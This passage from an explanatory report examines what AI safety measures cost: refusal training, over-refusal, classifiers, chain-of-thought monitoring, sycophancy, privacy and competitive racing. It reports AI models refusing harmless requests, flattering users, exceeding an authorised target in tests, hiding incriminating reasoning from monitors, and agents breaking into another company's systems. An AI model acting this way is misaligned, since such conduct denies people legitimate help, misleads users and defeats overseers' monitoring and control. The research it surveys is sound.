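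The loss from differential privacy is also the most likely to last, since extra computing power eventually stops helping. Better methods could reduce it, as Sinha and colleagues expect. But if private and ordinary training improve at the same speed, private models will remain about five years behind. Connecting a private model to a search engine might make up for its poor memory for facts but would not necessarily improve its common sense.

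Labour is a bigger obstacle than model quality when developers train only on data they have permission to use, at least for small models. Kandpal and colleagues checked the 1,000 largest web domains in their collection by hand and chose more than 2,000 YouTube channels, from which they transcribed over 470,000 hours of speech. They published the collection, so other developers can use it without repeating the work.

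### From small models to large ones

Tests on small models can understate the effect of restricting training data, because small models retain few facts even without the restriction. Fan and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions about *New York Times* articles. The unrestricted model answered 28.9% correctly and the restricted one 27.5%, compared with 25% for random guessing. An ordinary model with 7 billion parameters scored 36.4%. Larger models retain more of their training data, so the same restriction could lower their scores more.

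The amount of available text also matters more at a large scale. Qwen3 8B, an ordinary model that Kandpal and colleagues included for comparison, trained on 36 trillion tokens and beat Comma on most tests. Besiroglu and colleagues' formula implies that going from two trillion tokens to 36 trillion lowers a model's loss by about 0.04, roughly 40 times the increase in loss from respecting opt-outs at Apertus's scale. A company that used only openly licensed text would therefore probably fall behind at the frontier, even though Comma did well against models with the same budget.

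A safety filter uses a smaller share of the total computing power as models grow. The computing power needed for filtering depends on the amount of text, while training also depends on the size of the model. If O'Brien and colleagues had trained a model ten times as large on the same text, the filter's share would have fallen from about 0.8% to 0.08%. The filter might not work as well on a larger model, however, because a more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from the biology that remains in the training data.

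These experiments mainly measure changes in test scores and computing power, and none measures how much revenue a company would lose. Customers might not notice a difference of half a point, but many would notice a model that answers one trivia question in nine instead of two in five. A restriction could also save or earn a company money. Kandpal and colleagues note that lawsuits over unlicensed text could bring damages in the billions, and a hospital might pay more for a model that cannot repeat its patients' records.

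The experiments also mostly concern public text, which doesn't give one company an advantage over another. McKenna and colleagues argue that records of how people use a model reflect real needs better than web pages. For the seller of the office assistant, the most relevant experiment would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with customers' stored conversations and one without, and compare how well they do the customers' work. A company with millions of conversations could run that experiment, but it would have little commercial reason to publish the result.

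## Experiments on models: the cost of restricting behaviour

Developers can restrict a model's behaviour by training it further after its main training, or by adding other programs that check requests and answers. Researchers measure how further training affects a model's abilities by testing the model before and after. Their results range from a loss of two-thirds of a model's reasoning score to no measurable loss, and the training method and the choice of test account for much of the difference.

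### One model with two taxes

An early and influential measurement came from OpenAI. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Contractors wrote good answers for GPT-3 to imitate, then ranked several answers to the same request. A second model learned to predict their rankings. Finally, OpenAI used a trial-and-error method to adjust GPT-3 to give answers that the second model scored highly.

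InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues called this an alignment tax. But on requests from OpenAI's customers, the contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. The smaller model needs less than 1% as much computing power per word, so if performance is measured by the contractors' preference, the tax by Leike's definition is about −99%.

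Both results are correct because they measure different abilities. Customers asked the model to write something new in 46% of their requests, and asked questions about a given passage in fewer than 3%. The tests on which InstructGPT did worse therefore covered little of what customers wanted. Ouyang and colleagues also removed much of the loss by mixing ordinary text back into the last stage of training, and the contractors liked the answers just as much. But these results are weak evidence about how much teaching a model to refuse harms its other abilities.

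### What refusal training does to reasoning

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, tested refusal training on three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. They trained each model on 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. In one set of examples, DirectRefusal, the reasoning before every refusal was the same short statement that the model should not answer. In the other, taken from the SafeChain collection, a long discussion of the request came before the refusal.

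The table shows the results for one of the models, s1.1-32B. The reasoning score is the average across two mathematics tests and one graduate-level science test.

| Stage of training | Harmful answers to 1,000 harmful requests | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning to reason | 16.7% | 40.8% |
| After learning to reason | 60.4% | 63.4% |
| After DirectRefusal | 0.8% | 32.5% |
| After SafeChain | 30.8% | 56.3% |

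DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but the model then did worse on these tests than it had before it learned to reason. SafeChain lowered the model's score by only 7 points, but the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the requests. On the science test, DirectRefusal lowered the other two models' scores by about 15 points each. SafeChain lowered one of their scores by 1 point and the other by 8, and the model that lost 8 points became no safer.

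Huang and colleagues conclude that training a model to reason first and to refuse afterwards seems to involve an unavoidable trade-off. But their training method probably explains much of the loss. The training used 1,000 examples of refusal, repeated five times each, and no examples of a hard problem worked through to the end. With DirectRefusal, the model may have learned to reason less about everything. The training took only ten minutes on eight chips, so it required very little money or time, but it greatly reduced performance. Huang and colleagues note that their results may not apply to reinforcement learning, which DeepSeek used in the safety training of its R1 model.

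### How much of the loss better training avoids

Experiments confirm that refusal training can damage reasoning, but developers can avoid much of the damage. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on DirectRefusal, a set of refusal examples, and its average reasoning score fell from 57.8% to 18.5%. They suspected that the examples did harm because their style was foreign to the model, so they had the model rewrite each example in its own words before training on it. Rewriting avoided about three-quarters of the loss, with the score falling only to 48.7%, but it also lowered the share of safe answers from 99.5% to 96.3%. With another set of examples, rewriting avoided only 3 of the 17 points lost, so style does not explain all the damage.

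Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*, had models write their own refusals from the start and used a second program to discard unsafe ones. In a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the average rate of harmful answers on three tests fell from 47% to 23%, and the reasoning score fell from 64.9% to 64.4%. Reasoning declined much less than Huang and colleagues found, but safety also improved less.

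Lee and colleagues also applied DirectRefusal to Qwen3 models. They measured over-refusal with harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process.

| Parameters | Reasoning points lost | Harmless questions refused before | Harmless questions refused after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 4.3 | 5.2% | 83.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 0.9 | 1.2% | 61.6% |
| 4 billion | 0.2 | 0.8% | 32.0% |

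The reasoning loss nearly disappears in the largest of these models, which has 4 billion parameters. A likely reason is that Lee and colleagues trained a small set of added parameters and left the rest of the model unchanged. Size cannot be the main reason, because Huang and colleagues' model was eight times as large and lost 31 points after training on the same kind of examples. But the 4-billion-parameter model still refused almost a third of the harmless questions, which an experiment that tested only its reasoning would have missed.

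*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern with a more elaborate method, in which models were trained on harmful requests and on mathematics and coding problems at the same time. A 7-billion-parameter model's share of safe answers rose from 52% to 99%, while its average score for general abilities fell only from 65.5% to 64.8%. But it also refused 48% of harmless requests, up from 5%. Adding harmless requests to the training reduced that figure to 22% but lowered the share of safe answers to 96%.

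Sun and colleagues overstate their result when they say that their method effectively eliminates the safety tax. The average score changed little, but it includes a fall of 6 points on one coding test, partly offset by gains on other tests. The restricted model also received extra training in mathematics and coding, which could hide some of the loss. When they used the method on a model with 671 billion parameters, its general knowledge score fell from 86.6% to 85.3%.

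Training a model to be helpful can also make it worse at other tasks. In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model trained on people's judgments of helpfulness scored 3.8 points higher on alignment but 5.4 points lower on general abilities. When trained on a random subset of the same data, it kept 84% of the alignment gain and lost 2.1 points on general abilities. Some of the loss therefore comes from training on more examples than necessary. Teaching a model to refuse harmful requests may take very few examples. Xie and colleagues got effective refusals from ten, and Li, An and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSteer*, report strong safety with 100 and minimal losses on five tests of ability. This suggests that the models could already recognise harmful requests and needed only to learn how to respond to them.

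### The tax as an angle

Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, proposes a mathematical explanation for why safety training weakens some abilities and not others. A language model represents text internally as lists of numbers, and each list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Young assumes that safety and each capability correspond to straight directions in this space. Safety training moves the model's representations along the safety direction, and the alignment tax depends on how far this also moves them along the capability directions.

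The tax rate is

τ = ‖P_C v‖²

Here v is the safety direction, a vector of length 1, and P_C v is its projection onto the space of capabilities. The tax rate is the square of the projection's length. With only one capability, that length is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. The last column of the table follows from Young's formula for how much safety a developer can gain without changing the capability when training can move the representations only a fixed distance.

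| Angle between safety and capability | Tax rate | Share of the possible safety gain available without changing the capability |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0 | 100% |
| 60° | 0.25 | 87% |
| 0° | 1 | 0% |

At 90°, safety training does not change the capability. At 60°, moving straight towards safety changes the capability by half as much as it changes safety. A developer who instead moves at right angles to the capability can get 87% of the safety gain without changing the capability, so a tax rate of 0.25 does not mean that a quarter of the capability is lost. At 0°, any change in safety changes the capability by the same amount.

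That change can be a gain or a loss, because squaring gives the same tax rate to directions that point the same way and directions that point opposite ways. The rate is 1 both at 0°, where safety and the capability rise together, and at 180°, where every gain in safety reduces the capability. The rate therefore measures how closely the two are linked. Young calls it a negative tax when improving a capability also improves safety.

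Some of the overlap should shrink as models grow, because two unrelated directions in a space with d dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/d. By this reasoning, 100 unrelated capabilities would add about 2.4% to the tax rate in a model with 4,096 dimensions and 1.2% in one with 8,192. The rest of the tax would remain at any size, because some harmful and useful tasks need the same knowledge. Young's examples are persuasive writing, which uses many of the same skills as manipulation, and advanced chemistry.

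*Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) also argues that the tax depends on scale. Among eight related models with up to 12 billion parameters, those that did better on a reasoning test did worse on a truthfulness test, with a correlation of −0.99. Among larger models from several families, the correlation was above 0.78. These correlations compare different models, not the same model with and without a restriction, so they cannot show how much a restriction reduces a model's capability.

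Some training methods already use the geometric idea. Suppose a training step would move a model 4 units in a direction that affects only safety and 1 unit in a direction that harms reasoning. Sun and colleagues would keep the 4 units and remove the 1. When they left out both this correction and a related way of choosing examples, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 2.5 points lower in mathematics and 1.2 points lower in coding. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) uses a similar correction but warns that it protects only the capabilities a developer chooses to measure, and only when the steps are small.

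Young's account has the same limit, and it also assumes that straight directions represent safety and capabilities well. Researchers have found a single direction for refusal in some models. But whether a chemistry question is dangerous may depend on its subject, level of detail and purpose together, and one angle could not describe that combination. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of research on safety testing, cautions that finding the parts of a model that produce refusals does not show that safety as a whole is a separate filter. Young proposes measuring the angles before training to predict which abilities will suffer, but does not test this.

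### What deployed safeguards cost to run

Companies also use separate programs, called classifiers, to check a model's inputs and outputs. These leave the model's abilities intact but use extra computing power and sometimes block harmless requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports tests of such a system at Anthropic. On 5,000 randomly chosen conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. It also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

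For a company with a million conversations a day, that increase would mean 3,800 more refusals, though some of them might be justified. The extra computing is more than twice the 10% that Leike thought might be prohibitive. But customers would notice it only if the company raised prices, slowed the service or limited use, while they would notice a less capable model directly.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a cheaper design in which a simple check reads signals inside the model while it runs, and only suspicious exchanges go on to a more expensive check. This saves money in the same way as checking only an agent's dangerous actions. With invented numbers, if the simple check adds 1% to the cost of every exchange and the expensive one adds another 24% for one exchange in ten, the average overhead is 3.4%.

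Over-refusal has not fallen steadily from one model to the next. In Anthropic's own tests, Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, refused 0.23% of harmless requests, compared with 0.05% for the slightly older Sonnet 4.5. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 was much better than Sonnet 4.6 at refusing malicious coding requests related to cybersecurity, but refused more harmless ones. A month later, it described Opus 5's over-refusal rate as among the lowest of any recent model.

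Greater capability can lead a developer to set stricter safeguards, which block more harmless uses. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had chosen a wider safety margin for Claude Fable 5.1 because the model had become more capable in cybersecurity, and that its classifiers would continue to block some harmless uses. These classifiers gave fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* cites a company figure that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, after which a less capable model took over. That figure is not comparable with the 0.38%, because it covers all safeguard triggers and is measured by session, and a session can contain many requests.

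OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra, released that September, handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and refuses fewer harmless ones. OpenAI also reports that in a test with difficult or impossible tasks, Astra never went beyond its authorised target, while Sol, run without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time. These comparisons suggest that capability and safety can improve together, but they do not measure how much performance is lost to safety training. That would require comparing Astra with an equally advanced model without such training.

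OpenAI also monitors Astra for misbehaviour whenever customers have it use tools. The company says this has a "significant compute cost" but gives no figure.

### Readable reasoning

OpenAI's monitoring relies partly on reading a model's chain of thought, the steps it writes before answering. If those steps reflect how the model reaches its decisions, people or other programs can notice a harmful plan before the model carries it out. Keeping the reasoning readable is a design choice that can be expensive.

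When a model reasons in words, it repeatedly reduces thousands of internal numbers to a single word and continues from that word. A looped design instead passes the internal numbers through the same parts of the model several times before writing anything, so the model can do more of its reasoning without producing readable text. Suppose such a design achieves the same test score with 20% less computing power. A developer that kept the version that reasons in words would then need 25% more computing power than a competitor that switched, which is a 25% tax by Leike's definition.

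Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI used looped designs in Astra. Several AI safety experts told the magazine they feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Their alarm was not necessarily about Astra itself becoming harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry-wide standard. Such a standard would remove the advantage of switching first, much as a common speed limit does in Gan's model.

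OpenAI acknowledges that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's. The document published with Astra calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary text, and most of its concerns come from tests in which it instructed the model to avoid detection. It also says that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. Astra differs from Sol in many ways, so these findings don't establish that the looped design caused the decrease in monitorability.

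Gizmodo notes that the company's chief scientist and several of its other researchers had already co-written a 2025 paper that called readable reasoning valuable but "fragile". Customers, though, have little reason to pay for readable reasoning, since much of the benefit of catching a dangerous plan goes to other people. Other safeguards are also worth less when reasoning is harder to read, because a company may spend just as much on monitoring and detect fewer problems.

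### Costs that ordinary tests miss

Restrictions can also make answers less useful even when the model does not refuse. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) compared four large models with versions that no longer tended to refuse. They asked both versions harmless but sensitive-sounding questions in six languages, and another AI model chose the more helpful answer.

On the hardest of three sets of questions, refusals explained most of the difference in helpfulness between the restricted and unrestricted versions. On the other two sets, both versions refused about equally often, but the judge still found the restricted versions less helpful. When both versions answered, the most common reason for preferring one answer was that its information was more complete or easier to act on. Neither refusal rates nor most mathematics tests detect this kind of loss.

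The loss was generally larger in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai than in English, especially for two of the four models. In most of the models, restrictions improved safety by about the same amount in Chinese and English but reduced helpfulness more in Chinese. A company that tests mainly in English could therefore underestimate how much its safeguards reduce helpfulness for customers who use other languages. The size of the loss is uncertain because removing refusals from a finished model only approximates a model that never had safety training.

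Restricting a model's behaviour can weaken its reasoning, but researchers have reduced this side effect more than any other. They can check mathematical answers automatically, so they can see the loss and adjust the training to reduce it. The best methods of 2026 reduce it to about a point on average, at least in the mostly small models tested. Over-refusal has been harder to reduce, probably because the same question can be harmless from one person and dangerous from another. Checking programs still use computing power on every request, although cascades reduce the amount. Developers have the least reason to fix vague answers or unreadable reasoning, because neither lowers a model's score on the tests that companies use to advertise it.

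## Experiments and surveys on people: what users, buyers and developers choose

Tests on models can show that a constraint lowers a score, but not whether customers mind. Researchers can ask people what they want (stated preferences) or watch what they choose (revealed preferences). The two often differ, and what companies and governments should conclude from the difference depends on its cause.

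### Users who prefer flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or praise them too much. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 11 widely used models, then tested its effects on 2,405 people in the United States. The test material for the models included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the writer of each post to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases on average.

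In the first two experiments, participants imagined being in such a conflict and read a reply that approved or disapproved of what they had done. Half of the participants in the second experiment believed a person had written the reply. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that gave approving or disapproving replies. The table shows how much approval changed their answers, in points on a seven-point scale.

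| Question | First experiment (804 people) | Second experiment (801 people) | Third experiment (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far they had been in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The effects all went in the same direction, but they were smallest when people discussed their own conflicts, which is the most realistic case. The preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) had already reported that people trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again.

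This is good evidence that people rate flattery highly, but weaker evidence about what they would buy. Each participant saw only one kind of reply, so nobody chose between a flattering model and a critical one. Wanting to return is also only an intention. The experiments compared only approval with disapproval, so a model that tactfully explained the other person's point of view might be just as popular as one that flattered.

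Part of the harm is an externality because it falls on people who are not the company's customers, such as a friend who never gets an apology. Users may also be worse off without realising it, since participants often described the flattering models as "objective" or "fair". Participants who thought a reply came from an AI model trusted it less than those who thought it came from a person, but it changed their judgment just as much.

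### How a small preference can shape a model

Many developers train models on people's comparisons of answers, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT. This training can turn people's slight preference for flattery into a model that flatters very often, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose raters prefer the more flattering of two answers 55% of the time. In a standard version of the method, the program that learns to predict their choices gives flattering answers a score that is higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. Training then multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by

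e^(0.2/k)

where k measures how strongly the training method keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. If k is 0.05 and the model originally flattered users in half its answers, it will now flatter them in about 98%. If k is 0.2, the share rises only to 73%.

A company can reduce this effect by telling raters to mark flattery down, or by asking users weeks later whether the advice helped. But if it also chooses model versions by how many users come back, it may favour flattery again. Usage records are valuable partly because they show what customers want, but here they would mislead the company about what is good for customers.

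Cheng and colleagues think that training for immediate satisfaction has probably already made models more flattering, and that developers have little reason to stop it. They did not test this directly, because they did not train a model on participants' ratings. But companies do have some reason to avoid obvious flattery, as OpenAI found in 2025 when it withdrew a ChatGPT update for being too sycophantic.

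### Giving up privacy for small rewards

Many people say that they dislike losing their privacy. *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (Athey, Catalini and colleagues, 2026; the journal version of a study that first appeared in 2017) compares what undergraduates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) said about privacy with what they did. A 2014 project at the university encouraged the students to experiment with Bitcoin. Thousands of them had to choose a digital wallet, a program for holding and spending the currency, and the wallets differed in how well they protected privacy.

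In the experiment, students saw the wallets in random order, and this order affected which one they adopted, often against their stated views on privacy. A small reward also sharply reduced the share who protected their friends' privacy. Reassuring but irrelevant information made students more willing to give up data, while more information about the privacy trade-offs did not bring their choices closer to their stated preferences. Athey told Stanford News (2017) that people generally don't seem willing to take "even very small actions" to protect their privacy.

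If customers of AI products behave the same way, the seller of the office assistant could collect most of their conversations by offering a small discount or making storage the default. The seller of the restricted assistant would then gain little from promising to delete conversations, unless deletion were also the easiest option.

When students gave away their friends' details, they got the reward and their friends lost the privacy. This result shows that people will harm others slightly for a small gain, as Ana and Ben did to each other when they sold their data. It doesn't show how much the students valued their own privacy. The participants were also all students at one university, and few of them knew much about the product. People might be more careful with an assistant that reads their medical or legal correspondence.

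Researchers disagree about how common the gap is and what causes it. Chen notes in *Data Privacy and Digital Demand* that there is little agreement on how people's privacy concerns affect the data they share. One difficulty is that people who worry more may also use more digital services. Suppose Maria worries about privacy, uses 20 services and shares her data with half of them. Tom does not worry, uses ten and shares his data with all of them. A researcher who counted only the services that receive data would find ten for each and conclude that Maria's concern made no difference.

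### Missing information or indifference

Customers may choose the less private product because they don't care about privacy, or because they doubt that the other product is more private. Suppose the restricted assistant costs $20 a year more than the learning assistant, and a customer would pay $50 to be certain that the seller deletes her conversations. If she thinks the seller is only 30% likely to keep its promise to delete them, the promise is worth $15 to her, and she buys the learning assistant. Her choice alone would suggest that she values privacy at less than $20. If an audit she trusted raised the chance to 90%, the promise would be worth $45, and she would choose the restricted assistant.

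Giving people reliable information and seeing whether their choices change is a better test than asking a customer what she would pay for privacy, because the money would be hypothetical and she might imagine a guarantee that no seller can give. Athey and colleagues tried something close to this, and the information did not help. But their information explained the trade-offs without proving that a company keeps its promises, and customers of AI companies usually lack that proof.

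Indifference is a better explanation when people understand the difference between two products, can easily choose the safer one and still don't. The students' choice of wallet partly fits this, although some may not have been paying attention. The preference for flattery doesn't fit, because people who believe a flattering reply is objective have not chosen flattery over good advice. A company therefore can't use their ratings as evidence that they accept the harm.

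A well-informed buyer can also sincerely state a preference that her purchase contradicts, if one purchase makes almost no difference. The person in AI Impacts' example who hires a cheap AI lawyer may still vote for a law against such systems. She can want a rule that applies to everyone and still hire an AI lawyer while others are free to do so.

### What polls and purchases measure

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute reported a poll on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In the poll, 64% agreed that it should be prohibited until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it, while 5% supported the status quo. The institute campaigns for such limits, and a different question might have produced a smaller majority, but the gap is so large that wording seems unlikely to explain all of it.

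People nevertheless use the systems that already exist. According to surveys that Cheng and colleagues cite, nearly half of American adults under 30 have asked an AI system for relationship advice, and almost a third of teenagers have had "serious conversations" with one instead of with a person. This doesn't contradict the poll, because a person could want advice from a chatbot and still oppose companies building superintelligence.

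The poll is still weak evidence of how much people would give up for safety, because respondents didn't have to give anything up. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) estimates that about 40% of the stock market is tied to expectations about AI. Some supporters of a slowdown might change their minds if they expected it to reduce their pensions, while others might support it more strongly if they expected AI to take their jobs. Pollsters would learn more by describing these consequences in the question than by asking only about safety.

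Businesses can act on their concerns about AI without refusing to buy it. A hospital might say in a survey that data leaks are its main worry and still sign a contract that forbids the seller to train on patients' records and limits the assistant to one department. The worry would then have affected the design without preventing the sale, but sales figures alone would make the hospital seem unconcerned. The terms business buyers negotiate and the features they switch off are therefore better evidence of their preferences than whether they buy.

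### A race between pairs of people

Developers' choices under competition are hard to observe from outside. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people recruited online played competing technology companies. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved their company forward by 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved it by 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on it had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

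Players also earned points in each round. If both chose Safe, they got 1 each, and if both chose Unsafe, they got 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player got 0.6. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Players who tied faced the same risk, while losers faced none.

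The table shows what these rules imply for a race of nine rounds, the expected length. The last row shows how often participants chose Unsafe from the second round onwards.

| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected points each if both always choose Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Expected points each if both always choose Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| Expected points for choosing Unsafe once against a player who always chooses Safe | 109.2 | 103.0 | 99.4 |
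| Average share of Unsafe choices | 64% | 56% | 56% |

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two hypotheses before collecting the data. They expected participants to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected Unsafe choices to be related to a participant's general attitude to risk, which they measured by a choice among six gambles. The data supported neither hypothesis.

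The rules help explain why a higher maximum risk made no difference. A single Unsafe move beats a player who always chooses Safe, and in a nine-round race it carries a risk of only 10% even when the maximum is 90%. With a maximum of 10%, both players do slightly better if they always choose Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group after seeing the results of the other two. Its participants chose Unsafe somewhat more often, but 69% of them were South African, compared with 23% and 43% in the other groups. The difference in choices was no longer statistically significant in analyses that adjusted for such characteristics.

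After the registered hypotheses failed, the researchers looked for other patterns among the 338 participants in 172 pairs. The clearest was that people tended to choose Unsafe after their competitor did. In one analysis, a competitor's Unsafe choice multiplied the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 2.4, which would raise a 45% chance to 66%. In another, which allowed some pairs to be more inclined to choose Unsafe than others, the multiplier was only 1.3 and no longer statistically significant (p = 0.057).

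The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. In the most detailed analysis, participants who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe if both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. This result was only just significant (p = 0.048), and not significant when the researchers left out each participant's first-round choice. In a simpler analysis, participants who were ahead seemed slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

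Exploratory results need this kind of caution because researchers who examine many relationships are likely to find some by chance. If they tested 20 independent factors that had no effect, there would be a 64% chance of at least one result being significant at the usual 5% level. The link with the competitor's last move is less likely to be due to chance, since it was strong in several analyses and people copy each other in many similar games. But Fernández Domingos and Han warn that even this link doesn't show that one player's choice caused the other's.

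The researchers also modelled how strategies might spread. The model favoured always choosing Unsafe when the maximum risk was 10%, and starting with Safe and then copying the competitor when it was 90%. This fits the general pattern of the results, but the researchers chose the model's strategies after seeing how people had played, so the fit is not independent confirmation.

The experiment supports only limited conclusions about AI companies. Participants played for about 20 minutes for a few pounds, whereas companies have lawyers, investors, regulators and reputations, some of which encourage caution and others speed. A setback harmed only the player who took the risk, so the game left out harm to outsiders and disasters that all competitors share. Every participant also had a competitor, so the results cannot show whether competition made people take more risks than they would have alone.

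The most useful result for understanding AI companies is that participants tended to match their competitor, which formal race models also predict under some conditions. If companies behave the same way, visible caution could spread between them, as could visible risk-taking. But participants saw every move their competitor made, while companies can hide much of what they do.

### What employees of AI companies say

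Employees of leading AI companies described the same pressure in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026 and reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They warn that AI systems could soon automate AI research and that their capabilities might then grow faster than people can understand or control. They write that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but they do not ask anyone to slow down now.

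*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the signatory list from the first day, names 1,134 people, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The programmer Simon Willison gives a later total of 1,324. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, who know more than most outsiders about why companies hurry.

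But the signatories chose themselves. A rough estimate quoted by thezvi, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, is that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's. Employees who didn't sign may have disagreed, been busy, feared the consequences or not known about the letter. The count therefore can't show what most employees think. It also can't show that concern is greater at Anthropic, since signing may have been easier there.

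People can also sign the letter without wanting a slowdown. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, signed while saying he did not know "whether or when" one might be necessary. The letter's cautious wording probably attracted more signatures, but it makes each one less informative about what the signer wants.

Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape its language, according to Axios. The letter is therefore not independent evidence against the employers.

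Many signatories continue to build the systems they are worried about. Axios describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, although both would do better if neither raced. A company in that position, like the labs in the first race game, could sincerely ask for a common rule and keep racing until it had one, so continuing to build doesn't necessarily mean that the signatories don't take their own warning seriously.

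The same behaviour would suit a company that wanted to appear cautious without giving anything up. Supporting a specific, binding limit that reduced its own profits as well as its competitors' would be evidence that a company was sincere. Despite the pressure, a company can sometimes slow down alone, at least briefly and after a serious failure. Altman said that OpenAI had paused its own model training after its AI agents broke into another company's systems that July.

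## Natural experiments: what happened when access to data changed

Companies rarely publish the comparisons that would show how much customers' data are worth to them. But governments sometimes change how much data firms can get or use. In the 2010s, Chinese police forces gave some facial-recognition firms access to large amounts of video, and in 2018 the European Union (EU) made it harder to use personal data. Economists have used both changes to test the data claim.

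A natural experiment would arise if, for example, a new privacy law applied to firms in one country but not in a neighbouring one.

| | AI patents before the law | AI patents after the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected firms | 100 | 110 | +10 |
| Unaffected firms | 100 | 130 | +30 |

The affected firms filed more patents than before, but 20 fewer than if their filings had grown as much as those of unaffected firms in the neighbouring country, so the law's estimated effect is −20 patents. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that filings in both groups would have grown equally without the law. Researchers usually check whether they grew equally before the law, but that check can't rule out the effect of another change that happened at the same time as the law. If 15 of the unaffected firms' extra patents came from an investment boom that occurred only in their country,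 the law's real effect was only −5.

### More data: police contracts in China

A firm that analyses video for the police can use the same data, or a program trained on them, to build products for other customers. Beraja and colleagues describe a 2018 contract in which a city police department in Heilongjiang province required a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million face images. The firm could then sell shops a program that tracks customers and predicts what they will buy.

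Beraja and colleagues matched government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with the software registrations of 7,837 facial-recognition firms. Firms that win police contracts probably differ from firms that don't, so the researchers compared winners with each other. They called a firm's first police contract data-rich if the area it covered had more high-resolution surveillance cameras per person than the median, and data-scarce if the area had fewer.

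Three years after their first contract, firms with data-scarce contracts had each released about 5.8 additional commercial products, and firms with data-rich contracts about 7.7, after adjustment for general trends. The difference of 1.9 products is about 20% of what a typical firm had produced before its contract, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.8 to 2.9. The difference did not grow steadily, and it was statistically significant after one year but not after 18 months. Firms with data-rich contracts also released 2.9 more products for government customers, so they did not produce the extra commercial software by neglecting their government work.

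Data-rich contracts could have helped firms for other reasons, and Beraja and colleagues tested several.

| Other possible explanation | Test |
|---|---|
| Better firms won the data-rich contracts | Compared the firms' output before the contract, then adjusted for their age, capital, funding and earlier output |
| The contracts brought more money, a richer local market or different work | Adjusted for the contract's value, local income and the tasks it described |
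| The contract advertised the firm's quality | Looked only at subsidiaries whose parent company already had a government contract |
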